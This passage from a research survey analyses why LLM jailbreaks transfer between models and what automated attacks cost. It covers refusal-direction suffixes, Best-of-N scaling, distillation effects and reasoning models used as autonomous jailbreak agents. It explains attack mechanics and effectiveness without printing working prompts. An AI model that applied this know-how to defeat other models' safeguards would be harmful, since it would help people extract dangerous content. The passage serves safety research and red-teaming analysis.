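So a language that probably had less safety data isn't always a weak spot. Mismatched generalization can still explain this result, for instance if the persuasive phrasing in the attacks works less well in Spanish. But that flexibility is a weakness of the theory, because almost any successful attack can be described afterwards as exploiting either a conflict or a gap. Testing the theory properly would require predicting the gaps from the safety data before running the attacks, and developers of commercial models rarely publish that data.

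### Habits of continuing text

Xu and colleagues attribute the transfer they measured to "common generative priors rather than model-specific flaws", meaning tendencies that all language models acquire from learning to predict text. A model that has begun an answer cooperatively is likely to continue that way, and a model given an ordinary-looking task tends to complete it, even if doing so produces harmful content.

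They support this with the attacks that transferred best. LLM-Adaptive, which had the highest transfer rate, exploits models' tendency to continue a cooperative opening. PAP and ReNeLLM, which had the next highest rates among single-message attacks, divert the model to a task that looks harmless.

This is an interpretation of the results, since none of the experiments varied the habits themselves. It also doesn't explain why LLM-Adaptive nearly always worked on six of the ten models in the main experiment and hardly ever on the other four. All ten generate text one token at a time, as far as their developers have disclosed, so a habit they share can't account for the difference. Safety training or the developers' own filters must be able to override that habit.

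Some evidence also suggests that transfer involves more than a cooperative opening. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed strings that made models give harmful answers in a standard format with a stock opening. Some of the strings also worked on other models. Some of those models' answers followed the format, while others were harmful but didn't resemble it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that successful strings act as a general override of the model's instructions and don't merely force the first word.

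### Similar internal representations

Each layer of a language model converts the prompt into a long list of numbers called a representation. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) suggests that attacks exploit flaws in these representations and therefore transfer between models that represent text similarly.

The raw numbers of two models can't be compared directly, because the lists may differ in length and order. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model treats as alike. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, found the 100 others with the closest representations. Each such pairing is a link, and the similarity of the models is:

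similarity = links found in both models / links found in either model

If two models agree on 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, they share 50 of 150 distinct links per prompt, so their similarity is 0.33.

They then ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests against 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, collecting ten answers to each prompt from each model. They measured how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether at least one answer from another model would be harmful. The prediction was always good for highly similar models, but sometimes good and sometimes poor for less similar ones. The relationship was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

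This is a correlation, and similar models are often alike in other ways. Two Llama models may have the same training data, tokenizer and safety training, any of which could make them vulnerable to the same prompts. The 190 distinct pairs are also far from independent, because they come from just 20 models and each model appears in 19 pairs. Angell and colleagues chose the layer at which to measure similarity partly because it gave the best predictions, which would make the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

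### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity experimentally through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and on the student's own earlier refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. The student then served as the source model and the teacher as the target.

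They did this with three pairs of models from different families. The largest gain in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, when Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B. By the formula above, the two models' shared neighbours rose from about 44 of each prompt's 100 to about 59. Transfer to the teacher also rose in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new ones built on the student.

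The student came from a different model family and saw none of the teacher's refusals, so a shared safety dataset can't explain the rise. This result supports the representation account more strongly than the comparison of existing models does.

However, the result for the fixed set is weaker than it sounds. Neither the prompts nor the teacher changed during the experiment, so each prompt was just as effective against the teacher at the end as at the beginning. The set of prompts that counted as strong on the student did change, and it became a better guide to what would break the teacher, which is useful to an attacker. If distillation made the student harder to break, the same rise could occur simply because only the strongest prompts still worked on it.

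The new jailbreaks avoid this problem because their text did change, and they also transferred better. But distillation changes a model's style of answering as well as its representations, and either change could improve transfer. Similarity rose steeply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest the mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer. A useful control would be to train the student on answers from an unrelated third model. If transfer to the original target rose just as much, similarity to that target would not be the cause.

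Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks reflect a flaw deeper than a failure of safety training to generalize. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because two models with similar representations may generalize from their safety training in similar ways and so end up with the same gaps.

### Directions of refusal

Work on refusal directions examines the part of the representation that matters most for jailbreaks. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that they could make several open models refuse less by removing a single direction from their internal values, and refuse harmless requests by adding it. To find the direction, researchers average a model's internal values over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones:

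refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this to study suffixes, meaningless strings that an attacker appends to a request. For each suffix, they calculated how far it moves a request away from refusal:

push = (request · refusal direction) − (request with suffix · refusal direction)

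The dot stands for the dot product, which measures how far a representation points along a direction. If a request scores 10 alone and 4 with the suffix, the push is 6.

They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small or medium-sized open models and tested each suffix on requests other than the one it was built for. The push was the best overall predictor of success. Increasing it by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original one explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

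Almost all of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. Suffixes built on Llama often worked on Qwen, and the push on Qwen again predicted which ones would work. Suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama too rarely to find a pattern.

Their interventions had small effects. When they rewarded push while generating suffixes for Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and some settings lowered it. Rewording requests to bring them closer to the refusal direction made suffixes slightly less successful, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama. Push may be a reliable sign of a successful suffix but hard to use to improve one.

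The push can explain transfer between models only if the models represent refusal in comparable ways. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides evidence that some do. Its experiments used a fitted mathematical map to carry the refusal direction from one model to another, then strengthened or removed that direction in the second model. A flexible map could produce a working refusal direction by accident, so the experiments also carried over random directions, which didn't have the same effect. In one test, the attack success rate was 17.5% with the refusal direction and 82.5% with a random one of matching size. The result also held for a model with a different architecture. This is better evidence about architecture than the SoKs offer, though it doesn't show whether the same jailbreak text works on both models.

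Describing refusal as a single direction is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) derives separate directions for different categories of request, and Ball and colleagues found that shifts at right angles to the refusal direction sometimes predicted success. If refusal has several parts, a suffix could suppress the part that matters in one model but not the part that matters in another.

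### Text against images

Many commercial models accept images, and attackers can compute small changes to an image that make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open vision-language models and found that such images always broke the model they were computed on but almost never broke any other. An image computed against eight models at once broke all eight but no others. Images did not transfer better between models that shared a language model or a vision component. The researchers had expected transfer because computed text strings had transferred between models, and altered images transfer between image classifiers.

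In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, image attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models started out identical and had overlapping training data, an image made to attack one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. When they trained one model further on the same data, the image lost most of its effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. Like distillation, this further training is an intervention, but it moves the models apart and reduces transfer.

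This is puzzling if similar representations explain transfer, because many of these models contained the same language model. Gupta and colleagues, including Schaeffer, propose an explanation that distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation. They illustrate the difference with two networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently.

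The first network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and then multiplies it by weights w:

output = w · φ(x)

The second network rotates both the representation and the weights, so the rotations cancel and the output is the same as the first network's. Any change to the input x therefore affects both outputs equally, and an attack on the input transfers perfectly. If an attacker instead adds a fixed list of numbers, δ, directly to the representation, the output changes by w · δ in the first network and by w · (Qδ) in the second, where Q is the rotation. These changes are equal only if the rotation leaves the relevant direction unchanged.

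With a random rotation, the attack is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way, and its effect is usually tiny. If the representation contains H numbers, the average size of the effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first network, is about:

√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, a common size for models with seven or eight billion parameters, this is about 1.2%.

The difference is like that between marking a place on a map as "the church", which works on any map of the town, and marking it as "three centimetres from the left edge", which fails on a map printed at a different angle.

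The studies' findings are compatible because two models can place the same prompts close together, which matters for text attacks, while representing them with very different numbers, which matters for attacks that insert numbers directly. Angell and colleagues' measure depends only on which prompts lie close together, so rotating a representation doesn't change it. Gupta and colleagues compared the raw numbers in independently trained language models and found a cosine similarity below 0.05, where 1 means the same direction. Some of the same pairs scored as high as 0.99 on a measure that ignores rotation.

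Gupta and colleagues tested this with soft prompts, lists of numbers that an attacker with white-box access feeds into a model in place of words. The soft prompts rarely worked on independently trained models, but they worked across 13 versions of one Llama model that the team fine-tuned to different degrees on three datasets. The cosine similarity between those versions was above 0.9.

On this account, images behave more like soft prompts than like text because each vision-language model of the kind Gupta and colleagues tested has its own adapter that converts images into numbers for the language model. The attack transferred when they applied it after the adapter instead of before it. They also attacked 16 of these models with text alone. Strings computed on two of the models broke some of the other 14 nearly every time and some not at all. The strings tended to work better on models that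 shared a language model with the ones they were computed on, and the vision component seemed to make no difference.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that image attacks fail to transfer because of the adapter. But the mathematics describes an idealised case in which models compute the same function and differ only by a rotation, and real models differ by more than that. The soft prompts' success on the attacked model also varied a lot between random starts. Finally, the explanation covers only models with separate adapters, and some newer designs process images and text together from the start.

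Schaeffer and colleagues stress that failure to find transfer doesn't prove that it can't happen. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that a multimodal attack built on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 70% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 79% on Gemma 3 12B. That attack includes text, so the images may not be what transfers.

### Shared data and shared ancestry

Most developers train on large amounts of text from the web, and some train on answers from other companies' models. Either practice could give different models the same weaknesses. Comparisons of commercial models can't separate these influences, because the models differ in too many other ways and developers keep most details secret.

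In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same prompts break models whose training differs in controlled ways. They used 25 data recipes, each a source of text with particular choices about filtering and mixing. For each recipe, they took three models from separate pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models of one billion parameters. They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared which prompts broke each pair of models.

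| What the two models have in common | Average correlation between the prompts that break them |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The figures include a correction for chance, since 20 answers give only a rough estimate of how often a prompt works:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

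A model's reliability is the agreement between two halves of its own answers, adjusted for the smaller number of answers in each half.

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The pattern held for all 25 recipes, for smaller models with 150 and 300 million parameters, and when two people labelled a sample of the answers by hand. So shared training data alone explains little about which jailbreaks work on both models, at least among these recipes. The data recipe matters more for how often a model breaks overall, accounting for 49% of the variation, although the uncertainty is large (12 to 70%).

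Even models trained with the same random seed can have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same seed, data and code on their own hardware. The new models agreed with the original only slightly more than models trained with different seeds did. Tiny differences in how processors carry out the arithmetic apparently grow during training and lead to different weaknesses.

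Still, a correlation of 0.779 between models with different data and runs is high. All 150 models have the same design and safety training, and some jailbreaks are stronger than others. When the team removed the average effects of the attack template and the harmful request, on a subset of prompts that allowed this, the advantage of sharing a pretraining run rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The individual run therefore has the most effect on how well a particular template works with a particular request.

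The strongest prompts still transfer well between models trained with the same recipe. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from another training run. But the most effective of 91 templates was the same for both models in only 27% of such pairs. An attacker who tests one model can therefore find prompts that will probably work on others trained the same way, but can't reliably identify the best prompt for them.

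These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and the main measure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even if it contains nothing harmful. The advantage of sharing a run was almost the same with a different collection of public safety data (0.178, compared with 0.175), so the pattern doesn't depend on one dataset. However, this result doesn't show how far agreement would fall between two models with different safety training, which is the usual situation when an attacker moves from one company's model to another's.

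Fine-tuned versions of one model share a pretraining run, so they should have many weaknesses in common. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks computed on a released model transferred better to its fine-tuned versions than jailbreaks computed on unrelated models did. However, *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes computed on a model lost much of their effect on a version adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Both can be true, since a suffix may work badly on an adapted version of its source but still work better there than a suffix from an unrelated model. The adaptation in *Snare* is also part of a defence, so ordinary fine-tuning may weaken suffixes less.

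In distillation, a student model copies a teacher's behaviour without inheriting its weights, and what the student learns depends on the method. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers trained to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teacher's text picked up this behaviour only weakly, but those trained on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each token picked it up much more strongly. Every student, however, gained knowledge of a science test, even those trained only on number sequences the teacher had written.

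A company that trains a model on a competitor's published answers would therefore not necessarily copy the competitor's refusals. But in Angell and colleagues' experiment, training on text alone was enough to make a student model a better stand-in for its teacher. The general organisation of the teacher's knowledge affects every answer, while a planted trigger is a narrow behaviour that a student is unlikely to learn from harmless text. This may be why the organisation spreads through text so much more easily than the trigger.

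### Overfitting to the source model

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a computed attack overfits, adapting so closely to the source model's weights that it stops working on other models.

Researchers have measured how much each part of a prompt affects the model's reading of the user's intent. They ask the model to complete a short sentence about the intent, remove one part of the prompt and record how much the predicted completion changes. They repeat this for each part, then convert the changes into shares of influence that add up to 100%.

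In their main example, a request about building a bomb, the words "bomb" and "build" had 58% of the weight on Llama 2 7B Chat. When they added a suffix computed with GCG, the suffix had 63% of the weight and the two words had 15%. The model no longer identified the request as harmful and answered it. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the same suffix had only 35%, the two words had 26%, and the model refused.

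Swapping the two halves of the suffix lowered its success rate on the original model from 63% to 40%, even though the tokens were the same. This fits the idea that such a string works because of the precise order of its tokens rather than its meaning.

The example is persuasive, but it covers only one request on two small models from 2023. No later study appears to have repeated the measurement on newer or larger models. The shares are hard to interpret without a baseline. The suffix had 19 tokens and the request had five, so if the measure counts each token separately, an even spread across tokens would give the suffix 19/24, or 79%.

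Lin and colleagues made the same measurements for PAIR, which produces readable prompts, and these cast doubt on how much the measure explains.

| Attack | Share held by the added text on the source | Share on the target | Share on the source after swapping | Success on the target over 520 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (meaningless suffix) | 63% | 35% | 40% | 1.4% |
| PAIR (readable text) | 67% | 43% | 49% | 56.2% |

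PAIR's text lost 24 points of its share of the model's attention on the target, and the suffix lost 28, yet PAIR succeeded on the target about 40 times as often. A readable prompt can apparently lose much of the model's attention and still work, perhaps because what remains is a story or argument that the target can also interpret.

Results on other targets suggest that the strength of the target's safety training matters at least as much as overfitting. Suffixes computed on Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded less than 2% of the time on Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3.1 8B, but 92% of the time on Vicuna 13B and 96% of the time on Mixtral. If overfitting alone explained failed transfer, the suffixes should have worked best on the models most closely related to Llama 2 7B Chat.

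Llama 2 13B Chat and Vicuna 13B are especially useful to compare because both come from the same pretrained Llama 2 model but differ in their later training, which for Llama 2 Chat included extensive safety training. Part of the gap between them could be due to the judge, which checked only for refusal phrases, and the comparison has no clean rate. But Vicuna's answers also scored 3.2 out of 5 for harmfulness, while Llama 2's scored barely above the minimum of 1.

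Meade and colleagues found a similar pattern in the study now titled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024). Computed strings transferred especially badly to Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, whose developers had trained them on people's preferences between answers. Strings computed directly on these models didn't transfer reliably either. Strings also failed on some models without preference training, so a target's defences explain many failures but not all.

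Success rates vary less between models for readable attacks than for meaningless strings. Across six target models and the same 520 requests, the success rate ranged from 56.2 to 85.6% for PAIR, which writes readable prompts, and from 1.4 to 96.1% for GCG, which produces meaningless strings. This would be expected if readable prompts work through their meaning, which any capable model can understand, while meaningless strings depend on more accidental properties of a model. However, PAIR's successes were often mild, with average harmfulness scores between 1.5 and 2.4 out of 5.

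Lin and colleagues also designed an attack to depend less on the source model. Under this attack, GPT-4 responded without a refusal phrase to 97.7% of requests, and a stricter check confirmed harmful answers to 63.6%. This partly supports their account, but the new attack differs from GCG in several ways, so its success doesn't show that overfitting caused GCG's failures.

### Where the explanations predict different results

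These explanations are more compatible than the disagreements among researchers suggest. A copied attack works only if the target model responds to whatever the attack relies on, and does so strongly enough to overcome its tendency to refuse. Similarities in how the two models represent and continue text help meet the first condition, and gaps in the target's safety training help meet the second. Overfitted attacks fail the first condition because they rely on something only the source model has.

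Attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. For example, suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. A difference in safety training can explain this, because an attack strong enough to break the more resistant model is more than strong enough to break the other. Similarity between the models can't explain it alone, because it is the same in both directions.

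The explanations come apart when a developer changes one thing about the target and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the target | If gaps in safety training matter most | If similar representations matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Broader safety training on the same pretrained model | Transfer falls | Transfer changes little, unless the training also alters the representations |
| A new pretraining run with the same data and safety training | The same jailbreaks keep working | Jailbreaks keep working only as far as the new representations resemble the old ones |
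| A much larger model trained on similar data | Transfer falls if the safety training covers more kinds of input | Transfer rises if the representations of large models become more alike |

Overfitting predicts that computed strings will do badly in all three cases and that readable prompts will hold up better.

The contrast between Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat supports the explanation that broader safety training affects transfer, though only for computed strings. In Chang, Kuo and colleagues' experiment, most of the strongest jailbreaks kept working after a new pretraining run, but many weaker ones didn't, even though the safety training was the same. That is hard to explain by gaps in the safety data alone. The team has released its models' weights, so other researchers could check whether the pairs of models with the most similar representations also break on the same prompts.

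Much larger models matter most for the future, but there is the least evidence about them. Some researchers think that models' representations converge as the models grow, which is called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues point out that, if this is right, even attacks on internal representations might begin to transfer. Angell and colleagues found a closer relationship among their larger models, which is consistent with this. But the largest models they compared had 70 billion parameters, and outsiders can't make the same measurements on the leading commercial models without access to their weights.

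## How are attacks automated, and what does automation cost?

Researchers have written many programs that find working jailbreaks. On Llama 3 8B, the 13 attacks that Xu and colleagues ran used between about 900 and 444,000 tokens per request. Attacks that used more tokens did not reliably succeed more often. The attack that used the fewest tokens succeeded on 57.5% of requests, a higher rate than nine of the other twelve.

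### The loop

In most automated attacks, a program proposes an input, sends it to the target model, has a judge evaluate the answer and revises the input. It repeats these steps until it succeeds or runs out of budget. Of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues tabulate, 24 rely on feedback from the target in this way. Most of the other ten rewrite the request by a fixed rule or template. A program can apply such a rule to thousands of requests, but it doesn't use the answers to revise them.

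The attacks that do learn differ mainly in what guides the revision.

| Guide | How the search works | Access needed | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Calculates which changes to the input make a chosen output more likely (GCG) | White-box, or a surrogate model | The output to aim for and the search algorithm |
| Mutation and selection | Varies existing prompts and keeps the variants that do best (GPTFuzzer) | Usually black-box | A stock of starting prompts |
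| Another language model | A helper model reads the target's answers and rewrites the prompt (PAIR) | Black-box, plus a helper | Instructions for the helper |
| Reinforcement learning | Training rewards an attacking model for inputs that work | Black-box, plus a model to train | The reward and the training set-up |
| A planned conversation | A helper plans several turns and adapts them to the replies (ActorBreaker) | Black-box, with a service that remembers the conversation | Instructions, sometimes an outline of the strategy |

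The families overlap. GPTFuzzer uses a language model to make its mutations, so Hong and colleagues list it under two headings. Xu and colleagues list each attack under only one.

The judge is a weak point in every loop because the chance of a false alarm grows with each try. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of stopping at a false success. Researchers who then check the flagged answers by hand will record a failure, although the attack might have succeeded if it had continued.

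### Tokens and seconds

Xu and colleagues count all the tokens that the target and any helper model read and generate over all rounds. The table below combines these token totals with the success rates on Llama 3 8B from their main experiment. The last column divides each total by the success rate to give the average number of tokens used per success.

| Attack | Tokens per request | Seconds per request | Success rate | Tokens per success |
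|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttacker | 889 | 15 | 57.5% | 1,500 |
| Multijail | 1,827 | 106 | 47.0% | 3,900 |
| Flip | 2,406 | 10 | 19.5% | 12,000 |
| CipherChat | 3,890 | 30 | 20.5% | 19,000 |
| ReNeLLM | 5,682 | 48 | 66.0% | 8,600 |
| DrAttack | 13,734 | 283 | 15.5% | 89,000 |
| PAP | 13,790 | 48 | 39.0% | 35,000 |
| GPTFuzzer | 15,959 | 121 | 23.0% | 69,000 |
| BON | 28,781 | 127 | 11.0% | 262,000 |
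| AutoDAN-Turbo | 57,205 | 428 | 40.0% | 143,000 |
| PAIR | 74,162 | 112 | 37.0% | 200,000 |
| ActorBreaker | 81,789 | 336 | 68.0% | 120,000 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 444,005 | 668 | 97.0% | 458,000 |

LLM-Adaptive used the most tokens and was the most successful attack, but among the other attacks, success did not consistently rise with token use. ReNeLLM did almost as well as ActorBreaker with about one-fourteenth of the tokens. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a better-protected model, LLM-Adaptive succeeded only 5% of the time, compared with 40% for CodeAttacker and 79.5% for ReNeLLM.

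These costs probably understate what an attacker would spend on a resistant model, because a loop that stops at its first success runs longer when successes are rare. Hong and colleagues logged an average of 1.9 calls per request for GPTFuzzer on open-weight models and 4.9 on hosted ones, where it also succeeded half as often. (Their counts can include calls to helpers and judges.)

The experiment by Hong and colleagues also gives little reason to think that a helper model makes an attack stronger. On hosted models, attacks without a helper turned 27.6% of requests from safe to harmful with an average of one call each, while attacks with a helper turned 16.1% with an average of 3.7 calls. But a single method can reverse such comparisons. Attacks that disguise the prompt did 2.3 points better than the other groups on hosted models, but 1.7 points worse when the researchers left out one of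 them, CodeChameleon. The budgets were also small, which puts attacks that improve over repeated attempts at a disadvantage.

White-box access didn't guarantee success either. GCG, which requires such access, succeeded on 8.2% of requests to the five open-weight models. The same models answered 36% of those requests when asked plainly.

### Stable success and stable failure

Xu and colleagues measured an attack's consistency by the standard deviation of its ten results on each of 12 questions, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If a share p of the tries succeed, then:

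spread = √(p × (1 − p))

The spread is largest, at 0.5, when half the tries succeed, and zero when all ten succeed or all ten fail. An attack that works twice in ten tries has the same spread, 0.4, as one that works eight times.

LLM-Adaptive had the lowest average spread (0.03), which Xu and colleagues interpret as reliable effectiveness. But the spread would be low both on a model like Llama 3 8B, where the attack nearly always works, and on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where it never worked in the main experiment. Xu and colleagues don't name the target model for this test, so the low spread could reflect either consistent success or consistent failure.

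ReNeLLM had the highest average spread (0.44), making it the least stable attack by this measure. But its spread was above zero for all 12 questions, so at least one of its ten tries at each question worked. An attacker who can retry would prefer ReNeLLM to an attack that fails every time on half the questions.

Someone who wants to share a prompt or reuse it in a test cares more about whether it works consistently. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a request as broken only if all k tries succeed. This success rate falls as k grows, whereas the usual one, which requires only one success, rises. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ, so an attack that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

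### Changing the helper

When an attack uses a helper model, its success rate depends partly on the helper. Hong and colleagues tested one attack with four helpers, changing nothing else. Its success rate on Qwen3-8B ranged from 27%, when Qwen3-8B wrote the prompts itself, to 61%, when Vicuna-13B wrote them.

Vicuna is an open model from 2023 and far less capable than gpt-5.2. Hong and colleagues think its advantage comes from compliance, since it has little refusal training. It never declined to help, whereas gpt-4o-mini declined 12% of the time and gpt-5.2 14%. Refusals explain only part of the gap, because the attack still succeeded only about half the time when the two GPT models did help, and Qwen3-8B had the worst results of all even though it never declined.

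Together the four helpers reached 88% because they often succeeded on different requests. The two GPT models, for instance, had similar success rates but shared only 18 successes. But an attacker who wanted the 88% would have to run the attack with all four helpers, which multiplies the cost. Some of the gain may also come from trying four times rather than from using different models. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need to compare the four helpers' combined result with that of four runs using Vicuna alone.

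### Success against budget

The clearest measurements of how more tries affect success rates come from Best-of-N (BON), the attack that makes small random changes to a prompt. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) allowed up to 10,000 tries on each of 159 harmful requests and checked the flagged answers by hand. All the models they tested are now old, but the way success rates changed with the number of tries is still informative.

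The table compares two of their curves with what would happen if every request were equally hard and every try independent. Both comparisons start from the measured rate at 100 tries.

| Tries per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured | Claude, if all requests were equally hard | GPT-4o, measured | GPT-4o, if all requests were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 41% | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | 56% | 93% | 68% | 97% |
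| 10,000 | 78% | over 99.9% | 89% | over 99.9% |

(The paper's text gives the two measured rates at 500 tries the other way round, but they fit its own curves only in this order, so the names were probably swapped.)

The measured curves flatten because requests differ in difficulty. For example, if each try has a 5% chance of success on half the requests and 0.01% on the other half, then after 100 tries the attack has succeeded on nearly all the easy requests and almost none of the hard ones, or about 50% overall. Reaching 82% takes 10,000 tries in total.

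An attacker pays little for the first successes but a great deal for the last ones. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on an attack on GPT-4o with 100 tries per request. If the $9 covered all 159 requests, each success cost about 11 cents. On Claude, the next 9,900 tries per request raised the success rate less than the first 100 had.

The tries also have to produce different responses. When Hughes and colleagues sent each request unaltered 500 times, with the model choosing its words at random, they succeeded on roughly 3 to 19% of requests, depending on the model. With that randomness turned off, the extra tries gained almost nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes varied responses a condition for reporting Best-of-N results, and recommends publishing the number of distinct responses divided by the number of tries. A value near 1 means that nearly every try produced a different response.

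It also estimates how many queries an attacker needs for a first success. If k of M stored tries worked, the expected number in a random order is:

expected queries = (M + 1) / (k + 1)

If four of 100 tries succeed, the first success takes about 20 tries on average. The published figure is a median over only the requests on which the attack succeeded at least once, so it doesn't show how many tries the hardest requests take.

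A Best-of-N success rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries allowed. Hughes and colleagues report 94% for Llama 3.1 8B with up to 10,000 tries per request, while Xu and colleagues report 11% for the closely related Llama 3 8B. Xu and colleagues used about 28,800 tokens per request. Over 10,000 tries, that would leave fewer than three tokens for each prompt and answer together, so they must have made far fewer tries.

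### Predicting larger budgets

Developers would like to predict the results of a large attack from a small test. Hughes and colleagues fitted their curves with a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N⁻ᵇ

Here N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. Fits to only the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

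Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success per try varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They use this distribution to calculate how the success rate grows with more tries. They find that some models that look robust in small tests fail quickly under many parallel tries. Models may therefore rank differently after a thousand tries than after one.

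In the most recent work, *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law itself. Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows. In Biroli's model, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded eventually falls faster than any fixed power law allows. This would explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. If Biroli is right, a developer who relied on a power law would underestimate how often a very persistent attacker succeeds.

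Other researchers had reported that the failure rate eventually falls exponentially, which would be worse for defenders. Biroli suggests that this is an artefact of small test sets. Any finite set has one hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the chance that every attempt on that one has failed shrinks by the same proportion with each try. A larger set would contain harder requests, so the exponential fall would start later.

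Biroli's model has five parameters per target. When fitted to at most 100 variations of each prompt, it predicted the results for 10,000. Most of these experiments added noise to the language model's internal input values, which requires white-box access, although a check with altered characters showed the same structure. None of the language models tested was a leading commercial one. The result is good evidence against a simple power law, but it doesn't show which curve applies to a hosted service with its own filters.

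### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used a much simpler setup in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, later published in Nature Communications. They gave four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, a single set of instructions to jailbreak another model. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests, without further human help.

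The headline success rate is 97.14%, which Peng and colleagues repeat in their survey as the overall success rate. It counts the requests that got a fully harmful answer in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, which was 68 of 70. If each pairing had only a 10% chance of success on a request, independently of the others, about 98% of requests would still succeed at least once. The figure therefore gives very little information about how often one conversation succeeds.

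The rates for individual models are more useful, although, judging by their confidence intervals, each attacker's rate is also pooled over the targets and each target's rate over the attackers. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a fully harmful answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, o4-mini to 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%.

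The conversations clearly helped the attacks. When Hagendorff and colleagues made the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave fully harmful answers to only about 4% of them. They counted an answer as fully harmful only if it was detailed enough for a layperson to follow. But all four attackers were reasoning models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their success came from reasoning and how much from holding a long conversation.

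Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models could break the safeguards of earlier ones. Their results support a narrower claim, that some models available in 2025 could do this with almost no expert help. Qwen3 235B, a large reasoning model, often revealed its plan to the target or lost track of its role. General capability therefore isn't enough to make a model an effective attacker, and it may not be necessary. Peng and colleagues describe attackers with only 1 billion parameters that succeeded against much larger models after reinforcement learning trained them to find inputs for those models. Vicuna's results as a helper also suggest that an attack may not need a highly capable model.

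Differences between targets were just as large. Weak models sometimes resist an attack only because they misunderstand it. But Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 were both capable, so the gap between 3% and 90% probably reflects safety training more than ability.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

In the attacks described so far, people designed the search and a program carried it out. *Claudini* (2026) automates the design too. AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, received more than 30 published attack methods and their results. They repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it under a fixed computing budget and used the result to plan the next one.

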